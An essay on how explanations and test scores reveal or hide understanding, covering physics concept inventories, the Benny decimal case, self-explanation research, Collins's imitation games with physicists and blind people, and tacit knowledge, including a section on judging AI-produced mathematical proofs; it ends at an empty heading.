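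Some students still have this problem in graduate school. Hestenes interviewed 16 graduate students starting a course in advanced mechanics. Three of them clearly did not understand Newton's third law. Only two really understood why air and water push objects upwards. A third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, which says that the upward push equals the weight of the fluid the object displaces, but did not know that the push arises because pressure increases with depth.

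### Solving more problems

Eric Mazur, who teaches physics at Harvard, more or less believed until 1990 that students show their understanding by solving problems, and that reciting laws has little to do with it. Mazur (2007) recalls in *Confessions of a converted lecturer* that his students did well on problems he thought difficult and gave him good evaluations. Then he read articles by Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun, who had developed an earlier version of the test. They reported that students who could recite the third law still believed that a heavy truck exerts the larger force on a light car. Mazur at first thought his own students would not make this mistake.

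When Mazur gave his students the test, one asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or the way the student actually thought about these things. The student evidently knew that the two would differ. The class did hardly better on the test than on an exam about rotating bodies, which Mazur had considered far harder.

Mazur then began to set pairs of exam questions on the same physics, one with numbers and one without. In a pair on electric circuits, the numerical problem gave the voltages of two batteries and the sizes of several resistors, and students had to set up and solve two equations to find a current and a voltage. The other question showed a battery lighting three identical bulbs, A, B and C, in series, with an open switch on a wire that bypassed C. It asked what would happen to the bulbs and the current when someone closed the switch.

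The second question can be answered without equations. Once the switch is closed, the current takes the bypass, which has almost no resistance, and C goes out. The battery now pushes current through two bulbs instead of three, so the current rises by half, and A and B get brighter. But over 40 per cent of the students thought the current from the battery would stay the same and divide between C and the bypass. Many of the students who made this mistake still solved the numerical problem.

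Both questions carried ten marks. For 52 per cent of the students, the two scores were within three marks of each other. Another 39 per cent did substantially worse on the question without numbers, and 9 per cent did worse on the numerical one. Some students got full marks for the calculation and none for the question about bulbs. Mazur found the same tendency in many similar pairs of questions during the rest of the semester. A single scale of ability would not easily explain why some students did worse on one question and some on the other, but the 9 per cent may include people who understood circuits and made an algebra mistake.

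In *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, Kim and Pak (2002) found that students in Korea who had solved more textbook physics problems understood the ideas hardly any better than those who had solved fewer. By their own estimates, the students had solved between 300 and 2,900 problems, with an average of about 1,500. They had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but still had many of the well-known difficulties with basic mechanics.

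The students' estimates were probably rough, and rough estimates tend to hide a real connection. Even the least practised student had solved 300 problems, so the study cannot show whether the first few hundred help. But it does show that someone can solve a large number of textbook problems and still misunderstand what forces do.

A different kind of practice seems to work better. In 1991 Mazur began interrupting his lectures with short questions about concepts. Students thought for a minute, chose an answer, tried to convince their neighbours, and then answered again. Researchers measure a class's progress on the inventory by the share of the possible improvement it achieves, called the gain, *g* = (*S*after − *S*before) / (100 − *S*before), where *S* is the percentage score. The slides for a later talk by Mazur, also called *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (2012), draw on a large survey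 by the physicist Richard Hake and give a gain of 0.23 for traditional courses and 0.48 for courses that actively involve students.

Mazur also gave his 1991 class the final exam he had set in 1985, which consisted of conventional problems. The 1991 class scored higher, although he had spent less lecture time on such problems. The two classes had different students, so the comparison was not controlled, but it suggests that understanding the ideas helps students with calculations more than practicing calculations helps them understand the ideas.

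### How far to trust the test

All of this depends on whether the Force Concept Inventory measures understanding. The physicist David Griffiths distrusted multiple-choice tests and showed that a good student could argue validly for any of the answers to one question. Hestenes replied in 1998 that interviews had found nobody who understood the physics but got that question wrong. The question's actual fault was that too many students chose the right answer for the wrong reasons, and a later version of the test dropped it.

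Misreading is a more serious difficulty. Ten of the 16 graduate students whom Hestenes interviewed had moderate to severe trouble understanding English text, often because they overlooked small words such as prepositions. Hestenes and colleagues threw out two questions for this reason, but misreading may also explain some wrong answers to the rest.

In *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011) gave the test to 100 college students in Montreal twice within a week, without teaching them any mechanics in between. On average, the students changed about nine of their 30 answers (31 per cent). Yet their average total score rose only from 46.9 to 48.5 per cent, and the correlation between the two totals was 0.89.

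The totals stayed the same because the changes nearly cancelled out. About 10 per cent of all answers went from wrong to right, 8 per cent from right to wrong, and the remaining 13 per cent from one wrong option to another. Students repeated a right answer 82 per cent of the time, but a wrong answer only 57 per cent of the time. So we can infer little about a student from their answer about the truck, but their total score is a good guide to how they will do on the test a week later.

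It is less clear what the total score measures. Stoen, McDaniel and colleagues consider whether it reflects several things at once, including how well students connect physics concepts, their attitudes to the subject and their skill at solving problems. If so, a low score could have several causes. But this doesn't explain why students who can state the third law choose an answer that contradicts it.

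Some of the mistaken beliefs may also be rarer than textbooks for teachers suggest. The most famous is the idea that a moving object contains a force that keeps it going and gradually runs out, which researchers call "impetus". Earlier studies inferred this belief from the drawings of 33 to 75 per cent of students. Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, gave slightly modified versions of three of the old questions to students who had already studied forces at six American universities. In one question, students drew the forces on a swinging pendulum. In the original study, 63 per cent had drawn an arrow in the direction of motion. Even when Robertson and colleagues counted every horizontal arrow, the figure was only 14.5 per cent, ranging from 4.5 to 36.8 per cent between courses.

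Robertson and colleagues can't say why their figures are lower. Their sample probably included too many wealthy students and too few Black and Latino ones. The courses all drew on research into physics teaching, so one possible reason is that teachers have learned to deal with the idea. The study also didn't ask about the third law. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that today's students hold the beliefs that researchers found forty years ago.

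### False theories or fragments

The Montreal students often did not choose the same wrong answer every time, as they would have if they consistently believed that the stronger object exerts the greater force. Lasry and colleagues take this as support for the view that students have many small pieces of knowledge, and that each question brings some of them to mind. According to *Synthesis of Discipline-Based Education Research in Physics*, supporters of this view think that students put an answer together on the spot, so what looks like a fixed misconception depends heavily on context.

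Andrea diSessa, who developed the view, called the smallest pieces "phenomenological primitives", or p-prims, which are simple ideas that people draw from everyday experience and accept without question. *A Glimpse into How Students Solve Concept Problems in Rigid Body* (Coller, 2015) illustrates them with a spool on a table, with string wound around its narrow middle. One p-prim is that pushing an object makes it move in the direction of the push, and another is that pushing it off-centre makes it spin.

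If the string comes off the top and someone pulls it to the left, both ideas predict that the spool will roll left, and it does. If the string comes off the bottom and someone pulls it to the right, the ideas conflict. The first predicts that the spool will move right, and the second predicts that it will spin as if the string were unwinding, and so roll left. Most beginners follow the second idea, but the spool rolls right because it turns about the point where it touches the table, and the string pulls to the right above that point.

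Coller, who teaches engineering, gave this problem to seven of the strongest students in a class of 50. All seven had correctly calculated how a cylinder rolls down a ramp, which also requires considering how forces turn an object about its point of contact. None gave a satisfactory answer about the spool. One said that every time he used his intuition he was wrong, then justified his answer with the rule that a string must unwind when someone pulls it. Across this problem and a second one, the students gave 18 correct answers out of 28, but Coller could not find a proper justification for any of them.

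Across the whole class, students who did well on calculations also tended to do well on conceptual questions, with a correlation of 0.79. Calculation scores were therefore a fairly good sign of how a student would rank in the class, but even the best students could not be relied on to apply a principle when a question had no number to work out.

A teacher who thinks students hold a false theory will try to refute it, while one who thinks they hold fragments of knowledge will try to show them which piece applies where. On either view, a student may be able to recite Newton's third law but not use it when thinking about a truck and a car.

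### Words that answer a particular prompt

Feynman compared his students to a computer that responds only to the right keywords. They gave a complete definition when asked about "Brewster's angle" but had no answer when he said "Look at the water." This is recitation, in which a student has learned an explanation as the response to a certain prompt without learning to connect it to cases.

In Feynman's example, the students had to go beyond the definition and recognize that water is a medium with an index, that the glare they saw was reflected light, and that the strip in their hands would darken if they turned it the right way. These steps are simple, but the hint about the light from the bay was not enough for the students to take them. They saw the effect only when Feynman told them exactly what to do with the strip.

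Skill at calculation can have the same weakness. Coller's students always drew a force diagram when an exam asked for a number, but for the spool, two of the seven drew none, and most of the others left out forces or did not use the diagram to find the answer. The form of a textbook problem seems to have prompted the method. This would also explain Kim and Pak's result, because solving 1,500 textbook problems gives a student a lot of practice at choosing formulas for such problems and very little at noticing physics elsewhere.

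Exams often repeat the wording of the lessons, so they don't show which students can state a law but not use it. At the engineering school, Feynman heard a professor dictate that two bodies are equivalent if equal torques (turning forces) produce equal acceleration. The professor never mentioned that a door is harder to push open when heavy weights are on its outer edge than when they are near the hinge. Afterwards a student told Feynman that the exam would ask when two bodies are equivalent, and that the dictated sentence was the answer. Hestenes and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in American schools, where experienced teachers learn to avoid questions their students find too hard, including most that ask about ideas without numbers.

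Students can also memorize the answers to the Force Concept Inventory. Hestenes warned that simply telling students the right answers leads to rote learning that mostly fades within days. But a student who took the test before the learning faded would score high without understanding force any better.

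## Benny, a pupil whose explanations revealed what his marks hid

Benny, a twelve-year-old American pupil, seemed to understand decimals and fractions because he got good marks, but his explanations showed that he didn't. Physics students who recite a law they can't use, by contrast, seem to understand it because they explain it well.

Stanley Erlwanger, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, met Benny while visiting a sixth-grade class to help pupils who were struggling with mathematics. But the teacher regarded Benny as one of her best pupils, Erlwanger (1973) writes in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*.

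The class used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), in which pupils worked alone and at their own pace through a fixed sequence of exercises and tests. An aide marked the answers against a key, and pupils moved on when they scored at least 80 per cent. Benny had used the programme since second grade and was in the small group that had completed the most units. His teacher assumed he must have understood the earlier work to get so far.

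### Adding the top to the bottom

When Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, he wrote 1.2. His method was to add the top and bottom numbers, which gives 12, and then put in a decimal point. He could also say what his answers meant. When he turned 5/10 into 1.5, he explained that the 1 stood for ten and the 5 showed how many ones there were.

This method gives the same answer when a fraction is turned upside down. Benny turned 4/11 into 1.5 because 4 and 11 make 15. When Erlwanger asked whether writing 11/4 instead would matter, Benny said the answer would still be 1.5. The correct values are about 0.36 for 4/11 and 2.75 for 11/4. Benny also thought he could write .5 as any fraction whose two numbers add up to 5, such as 3/2 or 1/4.

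He had another rule for adding decimals. He ignored the points, added the digits as whole numbers, and then gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers had in total. For .3 + .4 he added 3 and 4 to get 7, counted two decimal places in total, and wrote .07. He placed the point the same way when he multiplied.

| Problem | Benny's working | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
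| 2/10 as a decimal | 2 + 10 = 12 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 429/100 as a decimal | 429 + 100 = 529 | 5.29 | 4.29 |
| .3 + .4 | 3 + 4 = 7, two decimal places | .07 | .7 |
| 2 + .8 | 2 + 8 = 10, one decimal place | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| .7 × .5 | 7 × 5 = 35, two decimal places | .35 | .35 |
| 8 × .4 | 8 × 4 = 32, one decimal place | 3.2 | 3.2 |

### How the rules survived the tests

Benny got the multiplication problems right because counting decimal places is the correct rule for multiplying. The problem .7 × .5 is seven tenths of five tenths, and a tenth of a tenth is a hundredth, so the answer needs two decimal places. When he added, he should have kept the tenths as tenths. On a page of only multiplication problems he would get full marks, and nobody could tell from it that he did not know what a decimal was.

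The exercises also let pupils copy a pattern. One set began with a model answer that turned the mixed number 6 24/100 into 6.24. A pupil who noticed that the whole number goes before the point and the top of the fraction goes after it could do similar questions without thinking about hundredths. On another set, Erlwanger watched Benny trace over the dotted numerals of the model answer and then work quickly through the rest.

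When Benny scored below 80 per cent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal, and he had learned that the aide would mark 2/4 wrong if the key gave 1/2. He concluded that a wrong mark meant only that his correct answer was in a different form from the key's, not that he had misunderstood something. For instance, he got 1.0 for 2 + .8 and 2 8/10 for 2 + 8/10, and thought these were two ways of writing the same answer. He agreed with Erlwanger that finding answers was like a game, and called it "a wild goose chase."

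Benny's teacher had little chance of noticing because the aide returned the marked work directly to Benny. The teacher would learn about a problem only if Benny mentioned it, and Benny did not think he had one.

### What the interviews added

Benny's explanations were a much better guide to what he understood than his marks were. He used the same methods each time, could justify them, and did not change them under pressure. This counted against a possibility Erlwanger considered, that Benny had forgotten his earlier work and was guessing. Anyone who had heard Benny's rule for fractions could predict that he would give the same answer for 4/11 and 11/4.

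Benny's explanations were useful partly because they were his own. The students Feynman taught in Brazil answered in the words of their lessons, so nobody could tell from their answers whether they understood them. No textbook contains the rule that 2/10 is 1.2, so when Benny stated it, he was almost certainly describing what he did. Erlwanger could also choose his own problems, such as turning 4/11 upside down, that there would have been no reason to put on a worksheet.

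Erlwanger visited the school for 45 minutes twice a week for eight weeks. After the first interviews he began teaching Benny about decimals and fractions, and interviewed him again five weeks after the teaching. Benny now correctly turned 29/10 into 2.9 and 8/100 into .08, so a test on converting such fractions would have suggested that the teaching had worked. But he still said that .3 + .4 was .07, and that 3/10 + 4/10 was .7. He thought both answers were right because the second problem had no decimals in it.

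Measuring things made Benny doubt his rules in a way the answer key never had, because he could always blame the key when his answers were marked wrong. He was 157.5 centimetres tall and his friend was 145.5, and he knew that their heights added up to 303.0, but his rule gave 30.30. He found similar conflicts in other measurements and, according to Erlwanger, seemed determined to explain them.

Benny is a single case, and cases like his became well known because they are alarming. According to *RYSK* (2011), a blog post about the article, this and other articles by Erlwanger came to be called "disaster studies". The article shows that a pupil can pass test after test with rules like these, but it does not show how many pupils did. Erlwanger suggested that researchers find out how the programme affected other pupils.

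### Explaining as a way to learn

Pupils in the programme studied alone, and Benny never had a reason to discuss what he had learned with his teacher or classmates. As a result, nobody heard his rules. He may also have missed a good way to learn, because research since the 1980s suggests that explaining helps people to understand.

In *Self-explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) asked students to think aloud while studying worked examples of mechanics problems, then gave them problems to solve. According to a follow-up paper, *The Content of Self-Explanations*, they were college students learning from four chapters of a physics textbook.

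The students who solved the problems well had explained the examples to themselves a great deal as they read, in particular by working out the conditions under which each step applied. Suppose an example about a block resting on a slope states that the slope pushes back with less than the block's full weight. A student explaining this line might say that the surface can push only at right angles to itself, so it balances only the part of the weight that presses into it, and that on level ground it would balance all of it. None of that is in the example. The follow-up paper argues that students who fill in such gaps gain general knowledge that helps complete their understanding of the principles.

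This study cannot show that explaining caused the success. It covered only eight students, and Chi and colleagues sorted them into good and poor groups by how well they solved the problems. The good students may have explained more because they already understood more, or because they worked harder at everything.

To rule this out, researchers have to make some students explain and compare them with others. In 1994, Chi and other colleagues asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each line of a text about the human circulatory system to themselves, while ten others read the text twice. The students who explained improved more from a test before the reading to one after it. Those who explained the most all ended up with a correct picture of how blood circulates, unlike many of the others. This last result has the same weakness as the 1989 study, though, because the students themselves determined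 how much they explained.

Many researchers have since repeated the comparison between students who receive prompts to explain material to themselves and students who do not. Bisra and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, combined 69 results and found that prompting raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted student did better than about 71 per cent of unprompted students.

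It is less clear why prompting students to explain works. A student who explains an example has practised explaining, but has also ended up with more information than the example contained. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* pointed out that the early studies could not separate these two effects, and that students might learn just as much if someone gave them the explanations. When it compared the two approaches, the preliminary results favoured students who produced their own explanations. Some of the benefit may come from the extra time, since explaining takes longer than reading. Explaining probably also helps by showing people gaps in their understanding that they had not noticed, as it does when they try to explain how a zipper works.

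In *Learning from examples via self explanations*, a chapter first published in 1989, Chi and Bassok report that the benefit of explaining depends on how accurate and complete the explanations are. Benny readily explained his rules to Erlwanger, but doing so did not correct them.

These experiments are good evidence that people who work out an explanation for themselves usually come to understand more. They are much weaker evidence about people who give a good explanation they got elsewhere, because the students had to produce their own.

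### Authors who may not understand their own papers

Theoretical computer scientists now face a problem like the one Benny's teacher had. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results proved by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement about problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. A computer had checked several of them. A correct proof used to be strong evidence that its author understood the problem, because it was so hard to produce one otherwise, but it no longer is.

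The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, had already changed its rules for 2027 because of generative AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers worry about talks whose speakers cannot answer basic questions about their own work. They also worry about the number of submissions, which STOC lists as 1,665 for 2027, up from about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

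Each paper must now come with a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should cover the problem and why it matters, the main ideas behind the proofs, and the difficulties the authors had to overcome. The speaker must be visible and may use AI to prepare the talk but not to deliver it. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

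A video like this can expose authors who have hardly engaged with their paper. Someone who cannot say why a problem matters, or which step of the proof is difficult, will struggle to fill 20 minutes. Preparing the talk may also teach authors something, at least if they work out the explanation themselves.

The video is much less useful against an author who has memorized a good explanation. An AI system can write the talk, the author can record it repeatedly, and nobody interrupts with a question. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects viewers to notice easily when a script comes from AI. That seems plausible if the author reads it aloud, but less so if the author has rehearsed it well. Fortnow also worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt non-native English speakers. They may understand a proof perfectly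 but explain it badly. Although STOC holds all the listed authors responsible for a paper, only one of them has to appear in the video.

Questions are harder to prepare for. For example, it takes a minute to memorise Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Multiplying together any finite list of primes and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that is missing from the list. If asked whether the new number is always prime, people who have only memorised the proof may well say yes, while someone who understands it will see that the proof doesn't require this, and may know that 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509.

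Some theorists want hiring committees to ask questions of this kind. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty, which recommends that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them. They could do this in a longer mathematical interview or a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a board. Fortnow thinks this advice is reasonable, partly because other evidence has become less reliable. Candidates may word their disclosures of AI use carefully once committees judge them on these, and AI now seems to write many recommendation letters.

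A candidate can also rehearse for an interview by asking an AI system for likely questions and memorising the answers. Rehearsing gets harder as the questions become less predictable, and a candidate who can deal with a changed assumption or an unfamiliar example probably understands the work. But the committee has to know enough to ask such questions and judge the answers. Erlwanger could see what was wrong with Benny's rules because he understood decimals. If a candidate presents an AI proof that hardly anyone has understood yet, the committee may not be able to tell whether a fluent answer is a good one.

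## The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Examining committees assume that a candidate who gives good answers to unfamiliar questions understands the subject. In 2006 the sociologist Harry Collins of Cardiff University tested this assumption on himself. He could not do the calculations of gravitational-wave physics or help build its instruments, yet most of the specialists who read his answers to technical questions could not tell him from a physicist.

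### Seven questions and nine judges

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space that massive objects send out when they accelerate. In 1972, Collins first interviewed the physicists trying to detect them, for a doctorate on how scientists settle disputes. From the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics with them over coffee and dinner, until he thought he could make reasonable technical judgements about their work.

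A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven questions to the sociologist Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers without the names, knowing that one set came from Collins. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that seven said they could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. *Nature* covered the result under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins dislikes the suggestion of a hoax, because he thinks his answers showed real understanding.

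One question was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky. It is, because a sphere is the same from every side. The early detectors were metal bars, which respond best to waves that arrive side-on.

The test left out much of what physicists do. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, acknowledge that the organisers banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the person's doctorate, and edited out obvious signs of style. The test also had no comparison group. If any well-read outsider could have fooled the same judges, Collins's success would be little evidence that his years among physicists made a difference.

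### A second test, with other outsiders

Collins supplied the comparison in 2015, when he was going to about one meeting a year and expected his knowledge to have faded. A physicist at Cardiff set eight new questions. One asked whether a single detector that picks up a continuous signal can work out the direction and distance of its source. It can find the direction, because the signal lasts for months and the Earth's motion shifts its frequency in a way that depends on where the source is. It usually can't find the distance, because a weak source nearby looks like a strong one far away. Someone who has memorised that physicists locate sources by comparing arrival times at several detectors might wrongly say that one detector can't find the direction either.

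The respondents were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, so the maximum was 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists | Mark from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
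| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Three astronomers or astrophysicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists placed Collins close to the physicists and well above the astronomers, one of whom had learned about the field from seminars, review committees and popular articles. The groups were tiny, but the gap suggests that scientific training and some reading are not enough to pass as a specialist. The two social scientists who marked the answers gave experts and amateurs much the same scores.

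Marking also tests whether a person can spot errors, and Collins separated the physicists from the other outsiders even more sharply than the physicists did. But he was wrong about one question, on the advantages of building a detector underground. He thought the main advantage was escaping the changes in gravity that occur when wind moves the air above, and he marked the physicists down for saying otherwise. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but he had missed the physicists' later finding that ripples in the ground matter more.

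### Expertise in the language of a field

Collins calls what he had acquired interactional expertise, which means command of a specialist field's language without the ability to practise the field. He contrasts it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. On his account, people acquire interactional expertise through years of conversation with specialists and lose it when the conversation stops. Managers of technical projects and reviewers of grant applications often rely on it, because they have to judge work they could not do themselves.

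Collins and Evans give an example from an argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Critics said that Barish's team needed to do more research on noise, unwanted disturbances that can hide a signal. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already come close to the required noise level, and that the longer arms would make up the difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the detector. It had not, although the full-sized detectors would need it. Barish said "Of course" when asked whether power recycling could bring noise that the prototype had never shown, but he regarded such noise as a matter of hard engineering work and not a fundamental problem.

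Collins's objection was not wholly his own, because he had taken the general worry from a disaffected LIGO scientist. But he recognized where it applied during an argument and asked the question that raised it. The Brazilian students Feynman taught could define Brewster's angle but could not connect it with light reflected off the bay. An interactional expert can make that sort of connection, at least in conversation.

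### Colour-blind people and blind people

Collins and Robert Evans, a colleague at Cardiff, tested the idea on other people with the imitation game, a parlour game that Alan Turing adapted into his test for machine intelligence. A judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who pretends to, and has to say which is which.

Their first games, in 2004, included colour-blind people. Colour-blind people grow up among people who constantly talk about colours, but people with normal colour vision rarely hear much about what being colour-blind is like. If immersion in talk is what matters, colour-blind people should pass as colour-perceivers, and colour-perceivers should fail to pass as colour-blind. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports this pattern. Judges could not distinguish people well immersed in a group's language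 from its full members, but they could pick out people who were not. The failures matter as much as the successes because they show that the judges could detect pretenders.

Collins and Evans later ran the game with people who had been blind from a very early age. Blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. But each judge wrote their own questions, some harder than others, and some people played more than one role. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) removed these differences in *The Modified Imitation Game* by giving everybody the same task.

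Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a road at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. One blind participant explained that cars going straight ahead in the nearest lane give protection from cars turning left. A sighted participant pretending to be blind mentioned listening for traffic and for the beeps of the crossing, which anyone might think of. Three groups of judges then read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who rarely met blind people, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around.

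The table gives each group's sensitivity, *d*′, which is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as the judge gets better at telling real from pretended. The percentages show roughly how often a judge with that sensitivity would be right if they had no bias towards either answer.

| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
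| Blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| Sighted specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

Blind judges were better than sighted judges at identifying sighted people who pretended to be blind, as Collins would expect. But sighted judges also identified blind people who pretended to be sighted more often than chance, which Arsal and colleagues had not predicted. The specialists, who had 13 years' experience on average, were not significantly better than the other sighted judges at identifying people who pretended to be blind.

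These results support a weaker claim than the earlier games did, namely that immersion helps people pass but does not make them indistinguishable. Even that claim needs some caution. The blind speakers were on average about 20 years older than the sighted ones, so their age may have given some of them away. Blind people's genuine descriptions were also nearly twice as long as the imitations, which may have helped the judges. And nobody could ask follow-up questions, though an interactional expert should do best when answering them.

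### Does understanding need a body?

The argument about what these games show began with a dispute over computers. From 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies that could move around and experience the world. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied by citing Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger answered that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and could build on that.

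Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, agrees with Dreyfus that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but argues, against Dreyfus, that one member can learn the language without such a body. There would be no language of tennis if nobody could play tennis. But once there are players, somebody who has never held a racket can come to understand the game by talking to them.

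Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis is that someone who has learned a field only through talk can in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They proposed it as a bold guess. They say they did not really believe it when they began testing blind people, and were surprised not to find its limit. They now think it needs changing to account for how some conditions present from birth affect the developing brain.

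The colour-blind players are evidence that people can talk convincingly about experiences they have never had. Independent work on blindness supports this. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes a study in which Judy Kim and colleagues compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people and concluded that the blind participants had gained a rich understanding of colour through language.

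None of this refutes Selinger and Dreyfus, because every participant had a body and plenty of experience to connect words with. A colour-blind person sees shapes and brightness, and a blind person crosses roads. Collins visited laboratories as well as talking to the people in them, so he did not learn from language alone either. Collins and Evans admit that it is rare to find someone who passes such a test after learning purely from talk. The case of Madeleine cannot settle the question either, since, as they point out, Sacks was not writing to answer it.

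Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "understanding". Collins and Evans use it for what conversation or questions and answers can test, and they accept that nobody can learn the practice itself that way. Selinger and Dreyfus can reply that this leaves out any understanding that shows only in practice. If understanding shows in several abilities, Collins had a good share of it. He could explain, apply ideas to new cases and spot many mistakes, but he could not calculate or build. Passing the 2006 test was good evidence of the first three abilities and no evidence of the others, which the rules excluded from the test.

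### Immersion in text and immersion in talk

Language models have no bodies and learn mostly from words. Dreyfus's argument counts against them, but Collins's seems to allow that they could learn a field, since he holds that a person can learn one from its language. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that these models come nearer to human socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, but he thinks they still lack it because they learn from the internet and not as members of a society. A child or a young scientist learns within a small group whose members trust one another and keep most other opinions out, whereas a model is trained on text from all kinds of people and has to rely on statistics to separate the reliable from the rest.

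Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that text is a poor substitute for talk at the frontier of a science. Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists recognised it as fringe science and ignored it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. Physicists learn what to ignore mainly through conversation, and little of this knowledge reaches print. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach similar judgements from the statistics of written text, but think it would then also reject radical new ideas that deserve a hearing.

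In 2015, Collins read the physicists' emails about a possible first detection of gravitational waves. The 104 messages came from 45 people, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. He could follow the technical points, but often could not tell how seriously to take a message because he did not know the writer. A few phone calls could have filled the technical gaps, but getting to know the people would have taken years.

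Tests on actual models are less conclusive. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked a panel of models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and only one or two models noticed the problem. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected the merger, because the signal from such a heavy black hole would be too low in frequency. But the prompt only asked for a paper, and a model may go along with a false premise that it would reject if asked directly. Collins and colleagues also did not report how physics students or astronomers responded to the same request.

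Collins and Thorne also argue that models seem to get smarter mainly because people write down more of the answers or correct the models by hand. That may explain why a model suddenly solves a puzzle that has been discussed widely online, but it is hard to reconcile with the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, which nobody had written down before. They accept that machines can contribute to research in fields where experts agree completely on the rules, and they might count mathematics as one of these. Their argument is stronger for sciences where experts still disagree about which results to believe.

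Speech is no longer a technical barrier, and Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversation, as Collins did. They expect that it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics before the specialism, which Collins also lacks. They would like to see such experiments, partly because researchers could vary how a machine learns in ways that would be unethical with a child.

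## Chick sexers and surgeons who cannot say how they do it

Collins could talk about gravitational-wave detectors well enough to pass as a physicist, but he could not have built one. Conversely, many skilled people do something difficult very well but cannot say how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built a theory of knowledge on such people. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell."

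### The rule that keeps a cyclist upright

Polanyi's best-known example is balancing on a bicycle. When a bicycle starts to lean left, the rider steers left, which brings the wheels back under the rider's weight. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, states the rule that the radius of the curve should be proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the angle of the lean. For small angles in radians, the radius that just stops the fall is *v*²/(*ga*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second and leaning by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, needs a curve with a radius of about 25 metres. Doubling the lean reduces the radius to about 13 metres, while doubling the speed instead increases it to about 100 metres.

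Hardly any cyclists know the rule they follow to stay upright, and Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing* that nobody could learn to balance by memorising it. He adds that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how they balance and still ride perfectly well. So a wrong explanation of balancing is no evidence that someone can't balance.

A scientist can film a cyclist and describe the movements, but Polanyi argued that the cyclist could already coordinate them before the scientist described them. A teacher can pass on a skill, but the instructions leave a gap that pupils have to close by trying until they find what the teacher could not tell them.

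Polanyi extended this to recognising things. Students learn to identify diseases, rocks and plants in practical classes, and he held that what they learn there "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures." This claim is bolder than the one about cycling, and researchers can test it by writing instructions for such a skill and giving them to novices.

### One minute of instruction in sexing chicks

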